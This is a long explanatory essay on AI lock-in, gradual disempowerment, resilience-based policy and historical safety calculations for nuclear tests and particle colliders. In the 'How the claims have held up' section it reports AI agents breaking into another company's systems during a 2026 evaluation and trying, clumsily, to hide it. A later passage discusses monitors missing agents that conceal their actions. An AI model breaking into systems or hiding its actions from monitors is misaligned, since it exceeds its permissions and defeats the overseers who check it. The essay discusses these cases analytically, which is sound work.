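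Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AGI-based institution could store its original values in artificial minds, correct copying errors digitally and keep backups in many places. It could also consult freshly reset copies and have many systems vote on hard decisions, to stop its AI systems from drifting from those values. If each of 11 systems had an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong about three times in 10,000. If the institution already dominated the world, it could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from arming.

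Voting wouldn't correct an error that all the systems shared. The argument also assumes that people can give AI the goals they intend. If they can't, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think misaligned AI could rule instead. They argue that such an institution is feasible, without claiming that anyone is likely to build it. They also note that the same methods could preserve liberal democracy.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a wider range of mechanisms. His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. He isn't confident that any of these will happen, but he expects events this century to settle a good deal of how well the future goes. In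 Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates from personal judgement that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Lock-in may not need to be complete at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for the possibility that a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. Suppose a world government has a 20% chance of falling in its first decade. If that chance stayed the same, it would have only an 11% chance of lasting a century. But if the government halved the risk every decade, it would have about a 65% chance of lasting forever. Risks that keep shrinking could help humanity survive, but they could also help a tyranny survive revolts indefinitely.

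### When could people still turn back?

Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as "effectively irreversible", but they believe people can still prevent it. Early on, people could undo almost any single step, for example by rehiring staff or repealing a law. Turning back would become harder as more institutions came to rely on AI and the people who knew how to run them without it retired. Losing craft skill could help to "uninvent" nuclear weapons, but here it would make the change harder to reverse.

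Their account suggests roughly four stages.

| Stage | What people could still do | What they would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists people, who still do most of the work | Strike, vote and set limits on AI | Employers are training fewer people |
| AI does most of the work, but people keep their wealth and votes | Tax AI and require human approval for major decisions | AI decides how most money is spent, even though living standards are rising |
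| Governments rely on AI for revenue, administration and policing | Act through officials who can still overrule the AI | Officials rarely overrule it, and elections change little |
| People can't meet their basic needs or influence the state | Very little | The harm is obvious |

As evidence of the harm becomes clearer, people have less power to act on it. Early signs could even be reassuring. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. Workers who judged the danger by their pay would see no problem while they had the most bargaining power. The point of no return would probably come during the third stage, when governments stopped needing their citizens' cooperation. Different countries could reach it decades apart.

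### Does slow harm leave time to respond?

A slow process gives people time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual catastrophe for including feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the process. People facing disruptive technology have often fought back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

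He also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy. This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global. But countries that limited AI might fall behind, leaving the most power with the states whose citizens had the least influence.

The main counter-reply is that gradual disempowerment would erode people's ability to respond. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers change sides. The Luddites didn't stop mechanisation, but the new factories still needed workers, who could later form unions and bargain. Workers whom nobody needed would not get that later chance to bargain. Jedlička accepts that past self-correction doesn't guarantee future self-correction, and that a failed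 revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. His argument makes smooth, unopposed disempowerment look unlikely, but protest would have to succeed while people still had leverage.

### What to measure

People who hold this view would focus less on listing dangerous inventions and more on measuring dependence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. They would also track how much popular culture people still create, how complex laws have become, and how far AI is involved in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power. Kasirzadeh wants oversight bodies in different sectors to share data and look for dangerous combinations, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole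 financial system. Liu and colleagues' scheme would also measure how uniform crops, software and power grids are.

Most of these things are easier to observe than a technology that nobody has invented yet, but no one knows what level would be dangerous. Laws were complicated long before AI. A company could also remain in control while letting AI make thousands of minor decisions, but a hospital could become helpless if it relied on AI for one essential task.

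A more direct test would be a drill in which a bank, ministry or power company worked for a week without AI and recorded how long its staff took to restore each service. If recovery took longer every year, people would be losing the ability to go back to working without AI, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

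## The view that societies can correct course as they go

Optimists about technology often doubt that anyone can pick out a dangerous path in advance. They think societies become safer mainly by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. On this view, governments should put less effort into predicting particular disasters and more into building a general ability to cope with surprises.

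### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) gave an early defence of this view in *Trial Without Error*. He wrote it as a letter to *American Scientist* four days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. He uses "anticipation" to mean preventing dangers before they do damage, and "resilience" to mean the ability to recover from unexpected trouble.

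Wildavsky argued that people find faults by using things. First models are rarely reliable, and the fewer trials people make, the more faults stay hidden. A rule that banned any trial without a guarantee of safety would have stopped the development of the steam engine. Early boilers often exploded, but engineers learned from the explosions and built better boilers.

He also thought that prevention uses up resources that people could keep for any emergency. Far more dangers are possible than ever occur, so most money spent guarding against particular ones protects against nothing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, from a think tank that campaigns against regulation, summarises a related argument of his as "wealthier is healthier". Richer people can buy better food, safer homes and more medical care, so an expensive safety rule could kill more people than it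 saves. If a country suffers one extra death for every $50 million its people lose in income, a rule that made them $10 billion poorer would have to save more than 200 lives to be worthwhile. The real income loss per extra death is hard to estimate, partly because much of what one company spends on safety becomes someone else's income.

Prevention can also replace a familiar danger with an unfamiliar one. As Contemporary Thinkers reports, Wildavsky warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead manufacturers to adopt one that people knew much less about. He also expected heavy prevention to concentrate risk, because only large organisations can afford to guard against every conceivable danger. Their smaller competitors would disappear, and everyone would come to depend on the same defences. Accidents would become rarer, but an unexpected one would do more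 damage. He therefore wanted countries to use several sources of energy, so that trouble with one would not cripple them.

Wildavsky didn't want to rely on resilience alone, because that would overload people's ability to respond. He would still have guarded against the most likely and most dangerous possibilities. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accept that if a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". That exception covers every irreversible catastrophe. His theory therefore allows precaution against them, but it gives little help in deciding which technologies the exception covers. Trial and error can't settle that question if society couldn't recover from the first error.

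### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's dilemma, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is new and hard to correct later, because by then people have built so much around it. In the early decades of cars, for example, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety, and by the time road deaths had changed that attitude, whole cities depended on driving.

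*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) connects the dilemma to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than the rules that govern it. Developers know more about their products than regulators do and can pay higher salaries, and interest groups lobby to keep rules that benefit them. Faster scientific progress, perhaps with help from AI, would make the problem worse.

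Both sides cite the dilemma because each emphasises a different half of it. Supporters of anticipation argue that people should act early because late control is expensive or impossible. Supporters of resilience answer that early action would rest on guesses. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, so that ignorance at the start does less damage.

Correction can work if the harm becomes clear before the technology is too entrenched to change. Suppose that a product becomes very hard to replace after 15 years. If its harm shows after 5 years, people have 10 years to act, but if the harm takes 20 years to show, the product is already entrenched. Closer monitoring might reveal the harm sooner, and keeping alternatives in use might delay the entrenchment. Both are useful even when nobody can predict what the harm will be, though they don't help if the harm is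 irreversible from the moment it begins.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar outlook to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades and under human control.

They argue that AI has little effect on the economy until companies turn new methods into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

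Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most serious. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep organisations cautious, which would give them time to find problems before AI controls anything vital.

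Their main policy goal is resilience, which they define more broadly than Wildavsky did, to include preparations that limit damage when something goes wrong. They favour early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences, all of which would be useful however AI develops. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because society would be badly exposed if that single barrier failed.

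Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously support making powerful models widely available, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI turns out to be more dangerous than they expect. They admit that wide availability could make a superintelligence harder to control. Wide availability would also be the hardest part of their programme to undo, since nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them.

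### Should governments act on speculative dangers?

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policies based on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for human extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are also uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce the danger might increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

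Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does terrible harm by pursuing goals nobody intended, to be speculative. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because more observation is unlikely to show that it can't happen.

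*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects setting speculative risks aside in this way. The asteroid YR4 supports the critics here, because astronomers kept measuring it until they knew the risk, even though that risk might have been zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research, so the practical disagreement is about whether to restrict AI while the research continues. Astronomers have years to track an asteroid that might arrive in 2032, but nobody knows how soon people would need an answer about misalignment.

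### How the claims have held up

Events in 2026 have supported the argument about slow economic change better than the argument about safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, cites average GDP growth and American unemployment below 5%. Employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Slow diffusion would look like this, but the early stage of a much larger change might too. In Kulveit and colleagues' model of gradual disempowerment, wages also rise at first. Change has come sooner in software and AI research, and Narayanan (2026) acknowledges in *What will be left for us to work on?* that capabilities in these fields are advancing very rapidly.

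The same two researchers point out that slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise. For misuse, their case depends on governments and companies strengthening their defences. They concede that the American government has done little of this, which they blame on slow, complicated policymaking. Restrictions on AI companies look easier to introduce, since a president can sometimes impose them alone.

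The claim that danger comes mainly from deployment has held up less well. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, before anyone had deployed them widely. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking.

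Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", which predicts that warning signs will appear while AI is too weak to do grave harm. The agents were far from causing a catastrophe, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. Whether the warning worked depends on what companies change as a result.

Both researchers accept that a sudden break with past trends would invalidate their framework. The most likely cause would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced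 in a test of open-ended research. But they expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test, so this result is reassuring only for now.

### Disasters that didn't happen

People who favour adaptation often point to failed predictions of doom. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale never came. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) credits urbanisation, birth control, and better production and distribution of food. World population growth has fallen from about 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1%. Nielsen thinks pessimists easily confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution", when one may come from somewhere few people expected.

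Governments contained a real danger to the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and they then phased out the chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

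The response to ozone depletion is a good example of correction, but it also depended on anticipation. Chemists had identified the cause eleven years before anyone reported the hole, so governments already had an explanation when the report came. The damage was also gradual and measurable, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there might have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem.

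A failed prediction of catastrophe can mean that the danger was imaginary, that people responded well or that they were lucky. Nielsen cites nuclear weapons as a reason not to be confident, because the world has only narrowly escaped a large-scale nuclear war. He says people have historically been very good at developing safeguards for powerful technologies, but doubts they can do it quickly enough for superintelligence.

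### What survivors can learn from survival

History contains no disaster that wiped out humanity, but no one would have survived to record one. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only outcomes they survive. It weakens the historical record as evidence that societies can correct course as they go.

Suppose that a technology is either safe, with a 0.01% chance of causing extinction each year, or dangerous, with a 1% chance. People begin by thinking that the two are equally likely, then use it for 80 years and survive. The chance of surviving that long is about 99% if the technology is safe and 45% if it is dangerous. An astronomer watching from another planet could have seen either outcome, and should now put the probability that it is dangerous at

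0.45 / (0.45 + 0.99) ≈ 31%.

People on Earth could not have observed their own extinction. On a strict view, their survival is therefore no evidence about whether the technology is dangerous, and they should still put the chance at 50%. An example from the philosopher John Leslie casts doubt on this view. If fifty marksmen in a firing squad all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to, even though he could not have observed his own death. If the same reasoning applies here, the survivors should agree with the astronomer. Even then, 80 years of survival would leave almost a one-in-three chance that the technology was dangerous.

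Near misses are more informative than survival, because people live to count them. In the table, near misses are assumed to happen ten times as often as extinctions would, so the chance of one each year is 10% if the technology is dangerous and 0.1% if it is safe. The table also starts from even odds that the technology is dangerous, and it does not count survival as evidence.

| Years with a near miss, out of 80 | Probability that the technology is dangerous |
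|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 99.7% |

A history with no near misses would be very reassuring and one with three would be alarming, even though humanity survived both. The nuclear record includes near misses. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. An optimist could reply that the safeguard worked, but if avoiding disaster depended on one officer's judgement, the same system could fail another time.

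These numbers depend on people noticing near misses and knowing how often they precede a disaster. Monitors catch clumsy AI agents, but agents that hide their actions well might leave no record. A decade without recorded incidents would therefore be good evidence of safety only if the monitors could also catch skilled agents. Testers could check this by secretly planting such agents and counting how many the monitors found. Some dangers would produce no near misses for even a perfect monitor to detect. If a physics experiment could destroy the Earth, every earlier run might look ordinary, so people would need some other way to judge whether it was safe.

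## Can calculation prove an experiment safe?

Physicists have calculated the danger of some potentially catastrophic experiments before anyone ran them, including the first nuclear explosions and particle colliders. In both cases they concluded that the experiments were safe, and they seem to have been right. How much trust the calculations deserved at the time is less clear, because another calculation from the same nuclear weapons programme, for the Castle Bravo test of 1954, was badly wrong.

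### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. They thought the heat of an atomic bomb might ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, making a far bigger bomb. Teller asked whether it might also ignite the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made other nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

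J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gas loses energy as radiation. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments. Meanwhile, Bethe did his own calculation, and in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*) he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Konopinski later did more careful calculations at Los Alamos. Just before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire.

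The physics was less complete before the test than Bethe implied when he insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" by then. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported Compton's estimates of how fast the fireball would lose energy. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists had only theory to estimate how much energy fusion would add. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make it look safer.

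The odds given in a popular story about the test are not good evidence of what risk the project was willing to take, because they don't appear to come from a surviving calculation. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the chance of catastrophe was slightly less than one in three million. Other versions say three in a million, which is nine times higher. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all.

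### Energy gained and energy lost

The calculation now available to the public is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. They assumed that some air had already become extremely hot, then asked whether fusion would heat it faster than radiation cooled it.

1. **The gain.** They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any common outcome could yield. They also assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched. In reality nuclei repel each other and rarely fuse, so both assumptions exaggerated the danger.
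2. **The loss.** Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
3. **The safety factor.** They divided the loss by the gain at each temperature. A result above 1 means that the air cools and the reaction dies out.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered, but it fell as the air got hotter. Just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, it was only about 1.6. They called this feature "disquieting".

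Their second argument was that no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. Fusion would release helium nuclei that travel up to 57 metres through air, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose much of the energy it needed to keep burning. Heating a ball with a 57-metre radius to 10 MeV would require the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A larger ball would also lose energy faster, because the X-rays would hit more electrons on the way out and pick up energy from them.

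The three physicists still saw a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

That work came later. In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions, without telling the experimenters why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, the Livermore laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air. Its director reported in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), that the simulation used fusion rates well above the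 measured ones, but the reactions still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

Four years later, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. They found that it would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain. This result is more reassuring than another verdict of "safe" because it shows how wrong the physicists would have to be for the danger to be real.

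### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers misjudged its lithium fuel, most of which was the isotope lithium-7. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006), they expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. This is plausible because physicists did know little about the reaction. A paper published on the day of the test gave a low figure for one way that lithium-7 can produce tritium, and by July Los Alamos had an estimate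 more than six times higher.

But the explanation is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. The two Los Alamos physicists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers made a different mistake, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. They warn that nobody may ever know the real reason.

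In the traditional account, the designers understood nuclear physics in general but left an important reaction out of their model of this bomb. A mistake in the equations of state would be a different modelling error. Experts seem to have misdiagnosed the failure for about seventy years, even in internal Los Alamos documents. Correcting one known mistake therefore doesn't guarantee that a calculation is sound.

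The designers' forecast for Bravo was wrong by a factor of 2.5. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the gain from fusion by that much, their narrowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, and very hot air would have kept burning. Their conclusion was still much safer than the Bravo forecast, because they had deliberately exaggerated the danger, while the forecast was a best guess that could be wrong in either direction. They also argued separately that no bomb could make enough air that hot.

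### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction for mistakes like these. A safety report can only estimate the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let *r* be that estimate, *q* the chance that the reasoning has a serious flaw, and *f* the risk of disaster if it does. The total risk is

(1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *f*.

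Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if the report is flawed. The probability that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is still about 10⁻⁹. The probability that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

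Ord and colleagues look for flaws in three places. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave something out. They put Castle Bravo in this category, based on the lithium explanation that Bates and Chadwick later rejected. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

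The estimate that one report in a thousand is flawed comes partly from retractions. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The rate in physics may be different. Some retractions involve fraud, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

The value of *f* is much harder to justify. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and if the danger is one in a billion even when the argument is flawed, the correction changes nothing. Someone could also use the formula to forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible way to do this, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause disaster. This answer is reasonable, but it means the correction matters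 only when someone has described a plausible mechanism.

They also apply the correction to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method was wrong and the report's figure was right, the estimate would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was about to start smashing gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light, and some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. The collisions might make a black hole, or disturb empty space enough to start "vacuum decay", a bubble of altered physics that would expand at the speed of light. They might also make a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains a third type of quark alongside the two in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract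 nuclei and convert them into the same kind of matter, one after another, until it had consumed the planet.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) found that well-established physical laws firmly excluded every scenario it considered. It also judged that a strangelet was more likely to form at the lower energies of older machines than at RHIC, though still immeasurably unlikely.

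Safety reviews have relied heavily on the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. They have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, so the experiment has already happened many times in nature. This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on a theory of what strange matter is like.

The safety argument based on cosmic rays hitting the Moon has a gap. Whatever such a collision creates flies off at high speed and might pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas in a collider two beams meet head-on, so the debris can move slowly enough to stay. In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. They reasoned that magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and dangerous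 ones would make those stars explode. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, they calculated a risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

With six billion people alive, even that limit of two in a billion would mean an average of twelve deaths a year. Ord and colleagues point out that the argument for it takes about thirty steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways a dangerous strangelet could escape such limits. He didn't dispute the theoretical reasons to think that negative strangelets don't exist.

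### A limit from the Earth's age

Observation selection effects also make the Earth's survival weak evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided this bias by using the Earth's formation date as evidence. Many planets are older than the Earth, and if catastrophes were common, most observers would live on those older planets, because few places would stay intact long enough to produce observers later.

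Suppose that half of all habitable planets formed five billion years before the other half, and that observers take equally long to evolve on each. If a catastrophe permanently ruined each region of space once every billion years on average, the later planets would produce only about 0.7% as many observers as the earlier ones (e⁻⁵). Observers would then be very unlikely to find themselves on a late planet. Using more realistic planet ages, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once every billion years. They put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

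A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that the method assumes a catastrophe would also stop planets from forming later. If the danger begins only once a planet exists, early and late planets face the same odds, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the risk. The reply also disputes the step from the natural rate to the collider figure. The first objection seems right for strangelets that destroy planets one at a time. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which would permanently ruin a whole region. Survival bias also matters most for vacuum decay, because astronomers could see strangelets destroy distant stars but could never see a bubble approaching at the speed of light.

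### Several arguments for one conclusion

The black-hole question came up again with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European laboratory. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek had written that colliders couldn't plausibly make black holes, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a new, three-layered analysis.

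1. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and it would already be gone.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime, or consume white dwarfs and neutron stars much faster than astronomers observe.

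Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. Ord and colleagues praise this design, and their formula shows why. The table uses the earlier figures and assumes that the one-in-a-billion estimate holds as long as at least one argument is sound.

| Arguments for safety | Chance that all are flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Two, fully independent | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
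| Two that share an assumption with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

Two arguments for safety are much better than one, but even a small chance that they share a mistake removes most of the benefit. The layers of CERN's safety argument rely on some of the same physics, though the third also uses observations of real stars.

Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis shouldn't settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number as an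 estimate of the total risk.

### Who should check the calculation?

A calculation deserves more trust when it overestimates the danger at every uncertain point and still leaves a safety margin much larger than the usual errors in its field. By the 1970s, the case against atmospheric ignition met this standard, supported by measured reaction rates and independent checks. The conclusion was probably already sound in 1945, but one of its main inputs had not been measured. The arguments that colliders are safe depend on less familiar physics, so they need support from observations and several separate lines of reasoning.

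The people who check an argument also need some distance from the project. The physicists who judged the ignition risk were building the bomb, and LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s. Before an underwater nuclear test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He admitted that nuclear physics wasn't his field, and his worry about the water was unfounded, but a good safety case should satisfy an outsider like him.

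Brookhaven's review was more open, but the laboratory's director commissioned it. Johnson (2009) reports in *The Black Hole Case* that the director chose four physicists, including Wilczek, who had already said in print that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". A delay could also have helped Brookhaven's rival, CERN. The laboratory therefore had an interest in the answer, although this doesn't make the review wrong. The reviewers also had no agreed standard to meet, because hardly anyone had examined how small such a risk would have to be to be acceptable, as Kent complained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

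It would be better if an agency that gains nothing from the experiment commissioned the review and set the acceptable risk in advance. The agency would still need specialists, because few other people can check the physics. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing them into a blue team that estimates the risk and a red team that tries to show the experiment is dangerous, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. The teams should finish before the machine starts, while finding a serious flaw could still stop the experiment. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survival bias in its safety case.

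## Can self-replicating machines be judged before they exist?

People who worry about molecular nanotechnology have spent forty years arguing about machines that nobody knows how to build, whereas the physicists who reviewed particle colliders had detailed designs to judge. This debate is an unusually long test of foresight. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace one of the earliest warnings from a scientist to a 1972 lecture by Freeman Dyson, who assumed that people would learn to make self-reproducing machines in the next century.

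### Engineering in advance

Eric Drexler calls his approach to molecular nanotechnology exploratory engineering, which means using established physics to work out what machines are possible before anyone has the tools to make them. In an exchange of letters published by Baum (2003) in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik.

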